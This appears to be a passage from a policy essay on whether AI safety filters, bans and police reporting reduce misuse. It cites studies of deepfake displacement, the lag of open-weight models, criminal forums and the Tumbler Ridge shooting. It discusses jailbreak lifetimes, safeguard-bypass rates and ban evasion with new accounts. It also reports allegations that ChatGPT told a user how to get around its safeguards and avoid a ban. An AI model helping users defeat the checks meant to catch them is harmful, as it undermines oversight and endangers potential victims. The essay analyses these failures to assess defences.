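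The friction formula leaves out displacement, but the earlier worked example, which uses made-up numbers, can show how much it matters. There, 23.1% of attempts succeeded with an unfiltered model and 2.9% without AI. Suppose a second, unfiltered model is slightly less useful, so the work takes 20% longer. Then 20.0% of attempts succeed with the second model, and even a perfect filter on the first can't lower success below 20.0% for people willing to switch. If the work took twice as long with the second model, the filter could lower success to 13.0%. For these people, a filter can prevent at most the extra harm that the filtered model would otherwise enable beyond the best unfiltered alternative.

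The evidence so far is mixed on how many blocked users go elsewhere. Most of the pornography viewing that American age checks blocked continued through VPNs, while Google searches for CSAM fell with no visible move to Yandex. Researchers can detect displacement only if they look at the places people might have gone. The counts of Grok's images on X couldn't show whether users had switched, because they left out Grok's own website, where people could have continued for free.

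### After a deepfake site closed

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) examines this question for fake sexual images. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. The president had already indicated he would sign it, so it was nearly certain to become law. A week later, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sharing fake sexual images, shut down, saying a "critical service provider" had permanently cut it off. The two events were too close together to separate their effects, so the study treats them as one shock.

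They then counted weekly posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025, a period that included 23 weeks after the shock. On 4chan, an anonymous message board, they counted posts in a section where people ask others to find or make sexual pictures. Website A is a large forum with a section for fakes, and Website B is an image-sharing site whose users tag their posts with labels such as "AI-generated". The researchers withheld both sites' names to avoid sending them visitors.

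Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used a method called a synthetic control, because a simple before-and-after count could pick up growth or decline across the whole site that had nothing to do with the law. They took the site's other pornographic sections and found the weighted mix that had most closely followed the deepfake section's ups and downs before 28 April. After that date, the mix stood in for what the deepfake section would have done without the shock, and the gap between the two is the estimated effect. To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the exercise for each ordinary section, as if the law had targeted it, and checked how many diverged as far from their own mixes. The p-value is the share that did, counting the deepfake section itself.

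In most cases, posting in the deepfake sections rose above the stand-ins. It should have dropped below them if the law and the closure had put people off.

| Site and section | What the researchers counted | Average weekly gap from the stand-in | p-value | Lowest p-value possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Website A, fakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
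| Website A, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 0.167 | 0.021 |

The extra posts equal roughly a third of the study-wide weekly average on 4chan, half on Website A and a ninth in Website B's AI section. The last two rows are consistent with no change. Website B's users choose their own tags, so some of the movement between its sections may come from users changing how they tag their posts.

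The 4chan result is the largest but the least certain. Only ten sections were suitable for the comparison, so the result's p-value of 0.10 was the lowest the test could produce. The paper marks it as significant for that reason, but it is weak evidence by the usual threshold of 0.05. The site had also been offline from 14 to 25 April and was still recovering when the House voted, though the outage affected the comparison sections too. There is less doubt about what people posted on the board. The researchers read 1,000 posts that opened threads and found that 86.1% asked for a fake sexual image of a real person, often someone the poster described as a girlfriend, wife, co-worker or classmate.

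On Website A, posting began to diverge from the stand-in in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Users may have anticipated the law, or they may have been reacting to Britain's Online Safety Act, which set a 16 March deadline for websites. Starting the analysis in mid-March instead gives almost the same gap, 763 posts a week, but doesn't show which explanation, if either, is correct.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity from one site to another, but their figures suggest that this wasn't the only cause of the growth elsewhere. MrDeepfakes had collected 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors in about seven years, or some 134 posts a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that many a week. MrDeepfakes was probably busier towards the end than at the start, and posts on different sites aren't directly comparable, but its former users can hardly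 account for the whole increase. Interest in AI-made fakes was probably growing anyway as the tools improved, and a stand-in built from ordinary pornography would miss that growth. If so, the shock might even have slowed a steeper rise without the study being able to detect it.

The study gives good evidence that neither the prospect of a federal law nor the loss of a leading site produced a visible fall at these three sites. There are precedents for this. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum in 2018. That same year, two large sites for sex advertisements closed after Congress passed two laws against online sex trafficking. Research by Zeng, Danaher and Smith, cited by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, found that advertisements and visits to offshore sites had risen within months.

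The study is a poor test of AI filters, however, because filters act when somebody tries to make a picture, and the shock didn't affect the image-making tools. People who could make a fake on 27 April could still make one in May, and needed only somewhere to post it. Three free sites were available, and the researchers found no sign that any of them was taking images down. The study also covers people who already belonged to communities built around these images, and such people will look for another community when they lose one. It doesn't show whether a person who had never heard of MrDeepfakes would look for it after a chatbot refused a request. The three sites are also only part of the whole, and nobody counted private groups or measured the total before and after.

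### How far behind are the models without filters?

If a chatbot refuses to help someone with malware or a pathogen, the obvious alternative is an open-weight model, though some criminals pay for AI services sold specifically to them. People who download an open-weight model can run it without a classifier and train away its refusals, which are only a pattern in its parameters. They can then share the altered copy, which others can use without any skill.

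Users often don't even have to go to that trouble. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It helped with offensive hacking without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the two governments' findings on Kimi K3 are similar enough to make the GLM-5.3 results believable.

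So open-weight models offer the unfiltered alternative that the objection needs, but not yet an equally capable one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) checked when a publicly available closed model had first matched the best open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

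Hacking ability matters more here than general ability, and several groups have measured it separately. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. AISI used its own hacking tasks and simulated networks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) names the closed models that GLM-5.2 resembled, so readers can work out its lag from their release dates.

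| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Distance behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
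| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

These estimates are rough. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores behind the October figure come from only a few tests. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for a test they have seen. Estimates based mainly on public tests may therefore understate the lag. None of the figures in the table is specific to biology.

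In earlier internal tests, AISI found that open-weight models trailed frontier models in hacking ability by 6 to 10 months, so by its measure the gap has narrowed. AISI warns that this gives defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

The alternative is also more than "a click away" for most people. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so a user must either rent powerful machines or use a company that hosts the model. A host can add its own filters, though a careless one won't. These obstacles are real for a casual user but small for someone with a budget and some technical knowledge.

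### What a few months are worth

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in June. Until June, the closed model's filter keeps the ability from people who can't bypass it. After that, anyone willing to switch can get it from the open-weight model. A filter on a closed model therefore delays access to each new ability by some months. A new delay begins whenever closed models improve, so a person who can use only open-weight models stays some months behind the best models for as long as the gap lasts.

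The wait itself prevents some harm, because some blocked users lose interest before an open-weight model catches up. In the worked example, users stay interested for 30 days on average, so about 5% would still be interested after a 90-day wait. If they stayed interested for 300 days on average, 74% would be. But only people who start soon after the ability first appears have to wait, since those who start later can download the open-weight model immediately.

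The larger benefit may come from what other people do in those months. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She starts from the observation that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while reproducing any given level of ability gets rapidly cheaper. Keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists means restricting a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. As the cost of that ability fell, a ban on access would have to cover more and more people and machines, until it was both intrusive and useless. Toner compares this to a world in which bomb-makers needed less and less uranium, so that inspectors ended up watching anyone with a large enough plot of soil.

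Toner proposes treating the time between the first clear warning of an AI ability and its general availability as an "adaptation buffer". In that time, the operators of power grids and hospitals could improve their security, and software companies could build the new models' abilities into defensive tools. For biology, governments could tighten the screening of DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and build systems that detect outbreaks early. Toner would lengthen the buffer by forecasting abilities sooner and modestly delaying their spread. She accepts safeguards as part of such a plan but rejects the idea that they could work permanently.

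Toner's essay is mostly about keeping models private, but its argument also applies to filters. If a company sells a model with no working filter, the buffer ends on the day of release. A filter lets the company sell the model for ordinary work while the buffer continues. The filter has to stop most people until open-weight models catch up, though AISI's universal jailbreaks show that it won't stop everyone.

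Hacking offers a test of how long restrictions can hold back blocked users. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself, to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In June, Anthropic released the related Fable 5 to the general public and began relying largely on filters to keep this kind of ability from attackers. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which had comparable skills, in mid-August, between four and five months after Mythos Preview's restricted release.

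But finding a flaw protects nobody until the fix reaches people's computers, and publishing the fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. With $1,000 of computing, the model could work out an attack that read a victim's files as soon as they opened a web page. The attack worked on six recent versions of the browser. Once open-weight models can do this, delays in installing fixes become more dangerous, and the buffer is most useful to organisations that can install them quickly.

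Vaccines and disease-monitoring networks take years to build, so the few months a filter provides are only a small part of the time they need. Toner thought in 2025 that this buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. If open-weight models have followed with anything like the usual lag, the buffer has probably run out, leaving people protected by whatever defenses governments built in the meantime and by the difficulty of the laboratory work.

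Toner concedes that the strategy could fail if several dangers arrive at once, if a new technique suddenly makes models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, or if the owners of critical infrastructure are too slow to change. One sympathetic reader added that defenders can't count on simply applying the newest model to the problem, because "automation isn't automatic" and they have to prepare first.

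Other readers disagreed with Toner more fundamentally. One asked why society should hurry to adapt when governments could try to slow AI development instead. Another feared that once powerful models had spread, it might be impossible to start restricting them. Both replies would matter if governments could agree on limits, but they don't count against filters themselves, since filters are useful even if AI develops more slowly.

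A 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, made a stronger version of the objection. It called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to worry less about guardrails and more about securing their own and companies' systems. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* supports part of this, noting that nuclear controls could at least rely on a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium. But better security takes time to install and is easier to install before attackers have the tools, so delaying their access by even a few months seems worth something. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that access controls become less practical as more developers can build advanced models, but it presents adaptation as a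 complement to those controls, not a replacement.

The buffer argument is awkward for the companies that make it, because it means a filter's value depends largely on people outside the company. If defenders do nothing with the months the filter gives them, it has only postponed the harm, and many of them don't know that their time is limited.

### Protection that goes with the weights

Open-weight developers can also create a buffer. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But two weeks is short, and users could remove any added safeguards once the weights were released.

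Moonshot tried a safeguard that users can't switch off. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that its new model got steadily better at hacking during the later stages of training. It traced this to security-related text in the training data and to security exercises among the tasks the model learned by trial and error. Before releasing the weights, Moonshot left both out and kept the general programming material. This was meant to make the model less able to hack, whereas refusal training would only have made it less willing.

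The company also trained a version without the cuts, so their effect can be measured. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. Each model received a program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81.0%. Their predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

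Leaving out the material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. It might hinder an attacker with more than three attempts even less. The result isn't surprising, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skills as writing and repairing one, which Moonshot wanted the model to keep. The new model was also built on Kimi K3, so it started with K3's existing capabilities.

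Blocked users can switch to other models, which further reduces the benefit of the cuts. On the same test, Moonshot reported a score of 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model. For an attacker who picks the strongest model available, the cuts therefore removed at most 4.8 percentage points, the difference between 85.7% and 90.5%. That roughly matches Moonshot's aim, which by Maier's account was to keep open weights from extending the limits of AI hacking. The company says Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This amounts to a voluntary three-month buffer, though Moonshot itself judges whether it has kept to it.

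Even so, someone who wants the missing skill back has to assemble suitable material and retrain a very large model, which should take far more money and expertise than removing a model's refusals. This kind of protection ought to work better where a dangerous subject overlaps less with useful ones. Hacking is close to the worst case, because many customers are paying for programming ability. The details of a few dangerous pathogens may be easier to leave out, though that would make the model less useful to researchers who study them. But one capable open-weight model with the details left in would be enough to undo much of the benefit, and Constantin notes that nobody can recall such a model once people have downloaded it.

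## Do filters and bans deter people who mean harm?

Making filters harder to bypass has a limited effect on determined users, because they can switch to an open-weight model that is only a few months behind. But a filter might also deter some people who could bypass it, if they expect the company to notice a forbidden request and punish them for it. From outside, this deterrence looks the same as friction (the effort a bypass takes), because no misuse occurs in either case. Researchers therefore have to find out what would-be offenders are thinking, and the best record of that is what they write to each other.

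### What criminals write about chatbots

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for terms such as "GPT" and "Claude". They kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025, and read more than 3,200 of them by hand. An AI model selected about four fifths of those because they seemed to be about AI-assisted programming. The researchers drew the other 600 at random and found this sample much more typical of what forum members were doing.

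Forum users had some success jailbreaking the mainstream chatbots at first. From late 2024 they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. At that rate, a fraud business that depended on a jailbreak would need about 50 new ones a year. Recurring effort of this kind reduces success the most in the friction formula.

These lifetimes come from users' complaints rather than measurements. They cover only jailbreaks shared on forums, and private ones may last much longer.

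Many users switched to sharing jailbreaks for open-weight models. These jailbreaks keep working, but the users found the models slower and much less useful than commercial ones.

Others tried "dark AI", chatbots such as the well-known WormGPT that sellers advertise as unrestricted and built for crime. Hughes and colleagues found many people asking for free access to these tools, but no significant evidence that the tools had helped beginners learn or produce working software. When the apparent developers of one product left the market, they admitted that anybody could get the same results by jailbreaking ChatGPT or using the free model they had built their product on.

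Hughes and colleagues, who are generally sceptical of claims about AI, think filters add enough friction to stop criminals from building large operations around chatbots, even when a single bypass is fairly easy. But they also write that such measures "do not and cannot deter motivated attackers". Their study therefore supports the friction argument but offers little support for deterrence.

*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026), a study led from the University of Montreal, contains more evidence about fear. It covers 163 conversations among 1,661 contributors to 21 forums between January and July 2025. Some of these forums admit members only by invitation or after vetting, so the study includes offenders who are more skilled than those on open forums. Its findings on criminal AI products agree with those of the larger study. The conversations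 mentioned 27 such products, but 21 came up only once or twice, and experienced members dismissed several as scams.

Experienced members assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with the police. One advised the others to imagine, whenever they opened a new chat, that the police had summoned them to an investigator's office. Experienced members also distrusted the criminal services, which they feared might be traps or might steal what customers typed.

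These offenders expected to be watched, but they mostly responded by taking more care. They recommended vague wording, used accounts that were stolen or in false names, and valued models that they could run offline. Jailbreaking made up 12.8% of the material that Dupont and colleagues coded, while offenders' worries about their own security made up only 3.2%. The low figure for security worries doesn't prove that fear has little effect, because people who were entirely deterred would have no reason to join the conversation.

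### Filters or lack of skill?

Both studies found that AI had done little to transform cybercrime by 2025. Lack of skill may explain this better than filters do. Hughes and colleagues report that beginners got little from AI programming tools because they couldn't tell when the code was wrong, and because they could already get ready-made attack scripts cheaply or for free. Most of the people who benefited could already program, and they used chatbots for ordinary tasks that no filter is meant to block, such as explaining an error message.

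The criminal chatbots provide a rough test of whether filters were the main obstacle for beginners. If they were, beginners using these unfiltered tools should have done well, but there is no sign that they did. Beginners also seem to have achieved little when mainstream models were easier to jailbreak. The evidence up to late 2024 suggests that lack of skill held beginners back more than filters did.

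The test isn't very good, though, because the unfiltered products often ran on weak models, which might have failed no matter who used them. After 2024, mainstream models got better at programming while jailbreaks got harder to find, so we can't separate the effects of the two changes using forum posts. A fairer test would give beginners a strong model without filters, and some open-weight models released in 2026 come close to that.

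Filters had little chance of reducing some kinds of crime. The forum users who got most from AI were running spam websites, selling hastily made e-books and deceiving people in romance scams. Much of the text they needed looked harmless. A classifier usually cannot detect from a friendly message or a page of marketing copy that a fraudster asked for it.

Fake sexual images are different, because the request itself is often recognisable. In 2023 one forum user was selling such pictures for $1 each, with discounts for larger orders. Hughes and colleagues take this market as a sign that filters had created a barrier, since customers pay only for what they can't easily make themselves. They suggest tracking the price over time to measure how well filters work, which is a good idea, although prices would also fall as the tools improved. A dollar is a small obstacle, but Grok posted millions of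 sexualised pictures on X when they were free.

Forums also give a skewed picture of who commits crimes. Anyone can join the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, so minor offenders and people who enjoy talking about hacking are probably over-represented. Skilled groups have good reasons to keep quiet about a method that works. Dupont and colleagues warn of this even in the vetted forums, and add that some posts there must come from undercover security analysts trying to fit in.

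Hughes and colleagues reply that a really useful method would normally have led to a trade in tools, services and tutorials, and they found almost none. This argument is persuasive for crimes that many people commit in similar ways, but much less so for a small group that would lose its advantage by selling the method.

Most importantly, the Montreal data end in July 2025 and the larger collection in December 2025, before models as skilled at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 appeared. If lack of skill was the main barrier for beginners, a model that supplies the skill removes it. There may therefore be more harm for filters to prevent now than when these people were writing.

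### Determined users who got through

AI companies publish reports on misuse they have caught, and these cover the kind of user who doesn't appear on forums. In 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its models to attack organisations and steal their data. Filters did not stop these hackers at first, nor did they deter them.

How much the hackers gained is less clear. According to Hughes and colleagues, Anthropic's account shows the hackers using the model to coordinate ordinary, freely available tools on a larger scale, without inventing anything new. They also cite a rebuttal that points to a high failure rate. Dupont and colleagues, who think more highly of Anthropic's account, note that the model's fabrications hindered the hackers.

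A company's misuse reports cover only the cases it noticed and chose to publish, and it generally doesn't release the underlying data. The reports are good evidence that capable groups do misuse filtered models, but they can't show how often this happens or how many groups went unnoticed. In each published case, the company failed to prevent the misuse but did detect it, though sometimes late.

People planning violence have also used filtered models, and Mother Jones (2026) lists several who used ChatGPT. A man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked it about explosives and avoiding surveillance. A boy who stabbed three girls at his school in Finland had made hundreds of queries over nearly four months. The man accused of a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 asked a practical question about his gun roughly three minutes before the shooting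 began, and got an answer.

OpenAI said that in the Las Vegas case ChatGPT gave only information that was already public, along with warnings. That may well be true, and it matters for judging how much ChatGPT helped him, but these people still weren't afraid to ask.

### What a suspicious request leaves behind

A filter that fails to stop a user can still help to catch them. Every request to a hosted model passes through the company's computers, so a classifier can flag it whether or not the model answers. The company may then close the account, call the police or fix the weakness that the user exploited.

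In August 2025, OpenAI said that when its systems detect a user who seems to be planning to hurt other people, they pass the conversations to a small team of reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may tell the police. It said it was not reporting people at risk of harming only themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

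In one recent case this worked as OpenAI intended. The company told the FBI about a 25-year-old Florida man who had told ChatGPT how he planned to rape and kill his former girlfriend, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report. In May 2026 federal agents gave the county sheriff's office two months of his messages. Officers checked on the woman and found that she had saved many threatening messages from him. They arrested him that month. He pleaded guilty in August in a deal for eight years' probation and no prison term.

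AppSo's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) adds that an automated system flagged the conversations before human staff reviewed them, and that the sheriff's office received them about six days before the arrest. Nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan. But because he had typed it into a monitored product, the officers knew his name, the specific threat and which woman to protect. IT之家 notes that OpenAI still rarely goes to the police on its own initiative.

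Detection is also limited, because a classifier can miss suspicious messages and someone has to read the ones it flags. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who can't keep up with the disturbing messages they are supposed to read.

Business accounts are another gap. OpenAI has more than 9 million users on plans that largely prevent the company from seeing their chats, and an industry source told Mother Jones that there is probably "no visibility" into violent ideas on these accounts. A specialist in threat assessment, which means judging whether someone is likely to turn violent, had handled about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots, most of them about possible violence in corporate workplaces.

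### What deterrence needs

The Florida man's arrest was a success for detection and a failure of deterrence, since he wrote the messages in the first place. A simple model from the economics of crime helps to show what was missing. A person holds back if

d × i × L > B

where d is the chance that the company detects the misuse, i is the chance that somebody can then work out who the user is, L is what the user would lose, and B is what the user hopes to gain. The quantities that count are the ones the person believes in. A company with excellent monitoring deters nobody if its users think it isn't looking.

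Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a user expects a 20% chance of being detected and, if detected, a 50% chance of being identified. The overall chance of being caught is 10%, so the loss must be more than ten times the gain to deter them. If a stolen account cuts the chance of identification to 2%, the chance of being caught falls to 0.4%, and the loss must be more than 250 times the gain. Because the terms multiply, a user who can bring any one close to zero has little to fear, however large the others are.

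The Florida man worked as an analyst at Goldman Sachs, so he had a career to lose, and the police found him easily. Presumably it didn't occur to him that anyone would read what he wrote. Telling users plainly that the company keeps records might change that. In the trials of warning messages on a fake pornography site, the warning that police could trace visitors was among the most effective. An AI company could run a similar trial by showing such a warning to a random half of the users whose requests it flags and comparing what the two groups do next.

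Such warnings have a drawback that wasn't relevant in the pornography trials. AppSo raises the worry that people who know they are being watched will censor themselves, so that those who need help hide the signs. The more a company frightens its users, the less its detectors will pick up. Ideally, a frightened user drops the plan, but if the user keeps the plan and stops talking about it, the police lose a chance to step in. Whether warnings do more good than harm probably depends on the type of harm users intend. A fraudster needs the model's help and loses something by staying away, whereas someone telling a chatbot about killing an ex-partner can simply stop talking.

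A provider cannot detect a user who runs an open-weight model offline, because it never sees the requests. Dupont and colleagues found that forum members valued such models partly for this reason, though others told them that a model on a home computer would never match the commercial ones. Monitoring therefore also helps by leaving cautious criminals with worse tools, but this benefit shrinks as open-weight models catch up.

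New accounts mainly make it harder to identify the people using them. One seller offered accounts with a $250-a-month Google subscription for $80 each, and Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in chatbot accounts and frequent requests for services that help people get around bans. Identity checks like those Anthropic has introduced should make it harder to open an account under a false name. They help less with stolen accounts, because the original owner has already passed the check.

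People differ most in what they stand to lose. A user with a false name who loses an account loses at most the price of another one. Clymer and colleagues count a ban only as a delay in their safety case. A hacker who works for a government may have that government's protection from foreign police. Many people who plan mass shootings are suicidal, as Mother Jones points out, and the threat of prison means little to someone who expects to die.

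Deterrence should work best on people who have their real name on the account and a job or reputation to protect. Many of them are opportunists whom a minor obstacle would have stopped anyway, while the people who could do the most damage are often the hardest to deter.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had been describing scenarios involving gun violence. Staff reviewed the account, and some debated whether to tell the police. The company's leaders decided that the case didn't meet their threshold for doing so, a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. They banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

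On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed two family members at home and then five children and an educator at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then died by suicide. OpenAI began contacting the Canadian police two days later. After the police named the attacker, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for spotting banned users had missed. OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed the ban, the decision not to report it and the second account in a letter to Canada's minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026).

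The filter flagged the account eight months before the attack, and people reviewed what it had found, but the steps that were supposed to follow failed. The ban closed the one account that OpenAI's reviewers had been looking at, and it didn't stop the user from returning to the same product, let alone trying another.

People who work in threat assessment weren't surprised. One with decades of experience told Mother Jones that people often get round bans on many kinds of platform and carry on. A source in Canadian law enforcement guessed that the company had been trying to limit its own risk by cutting ties and letting the person use some other chatbot. Whatever the motive, if a company bans someone without telling the police, it can no longer monitor a person it has just decided is dangerous. When reviewers are seriously worried about violence, it may sometimes be safer to leave the account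 open, limit what the model will say and call for help.

A report might have prevented the attack, but it might also have changed nothing, since the police already knew the attacker. They had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire. At one point they had also taken guns from the house and later returned them, though she used other guns in the attack. She also had a history of involuntary hospital treatment.

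In her letter, O'Leary said OpenAI had made its criteria for reporting more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company can treat the risk as imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She said that under the new rules, OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds at which its automated systems flag a conversation.

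The first change seems to have come before the shooting, since Global News noted at the time that OpenAI had begun loosening its criteria "several months ago". Apparently nobody applied the new criteria to the accounts the company had already banned. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March the minister asked OpenAI to apply them to every message it had flagged in the past year. A detector's old records can be useful long after the first decision, but only if somebody looks at them again. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*), and families of the victims sued the company.

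Later reports make the filters look worse, though outsiders can't yet check the reports. In September Mother Jones published what it said were parts of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. By the magazine's account, ChatGPT had explained how to get around its own safeguards, but the magazine didn't describe its sources (The Canadian Press, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*, 2026). The chatbot also reportedly gave tips on avoiding another ban (MobileSyrup, *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter*, 2026). A November report alleged that it had given advice on weapon accessories in the months before the attack (Joveski, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, 2026).

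If these accounts are accurate, the model was helping a user defeat the system meant to catch her. The Canadian Press reported in October that British Columbia's privacy commissioner had ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the case, and that OpenAI was challenging the order.

OpenAI announced more changes on 30 October. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, regardless of who asks or why, and will answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contain warning signs. OpenAI is also working on ways to end conversations in which somebody seems fixated on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), which summarises the company's post. The first two changes reduce the help an attacker gets. Ending a conversation could have the same drawback as a ban if the person carries on somewhere else.

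### Counting bans and police reports

In the same post, OpenAI gave a rare figure, saying it had made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It gave no breakdown and no earlier figure for comparison, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Even less is known about Anthropic's reports. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two conversations that the company reported to the police within six weeks and finds no published threshold for doing so.

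OpenAI said earlier in the year that ChatGPT had more than 800 million users and handled over 2.5 billion queries a day. On those figures, 200 reports to the police in three months is about one for every 4 million users, or one for every 1.15 billion queries. Whether that is too few depends on how many users were really planning violence, which nobody knows. If there were 250 of them, 200 correct reports would be an impressive result, but if there were 20,000, it would be a very poor one.

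The 200 reports may not all have been correct either. Michael German, a former FBI agent who now works on civil liberties, told Mother Jones that monitoring of this kind "produces lots of false alarms". A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose 800 of ChatGPT's 800 million users are planning an attack, and a very good classifier flags 90% of them and one in 10,000 other users. It would flag 720 dangerous people and about 80,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged users would be a real threat.

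Human reviewers have to find the 720 only from what people have typed. If they report too many people, the police waste time and frighten innocent people, including novelists and people with intrusive thoughts, but if they report too few, they miss cases like Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI has now lowered its threshold for reporting. Outsiders can't judge whether the new threshold is too low or still too high without knowing how many of the 200 reports led the police to a real danger.

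Totals of banned accounts are even harder to interpret. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but a person who opens ten accounts and loses them all adds ten to that total. A rising total could mean that the company is catching more misuse, that more people are attempting it, or that bans deter few people and the same ones keep coming back.

OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The report could help by giving the number of conversations flagged, the share that reviewers passed to the police, and what the police found when they followed up. The most useful figures on deterrence would be how many banned users OpenAI later caught on new accounts and how long they had been using those accounts before being caught.

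## Do filters protect the public or the company's legal position?

OpenAI flagged and banned the future Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025. In court, the company can cite the record of this as evidence that it looks for dangerous users, and the victims' families can use the same record to show that it knew about this one. Filters often produce both kinds of evidence, so the threat of a lawsuit might lead companies to build filters that prevent harm, or only filters that would make a good impression on a jury.

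### The legal ideas

American courts have two main ways to hold a company responsible for an injury. In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, meaning the care a sensible company would have taken in its position. In a strict product liability claim, the company can be liable even if it was careful, as long as the product was defective and the defect caused the harm.

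Learned Hand, an American judge, put reasonable care into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

B < P × L

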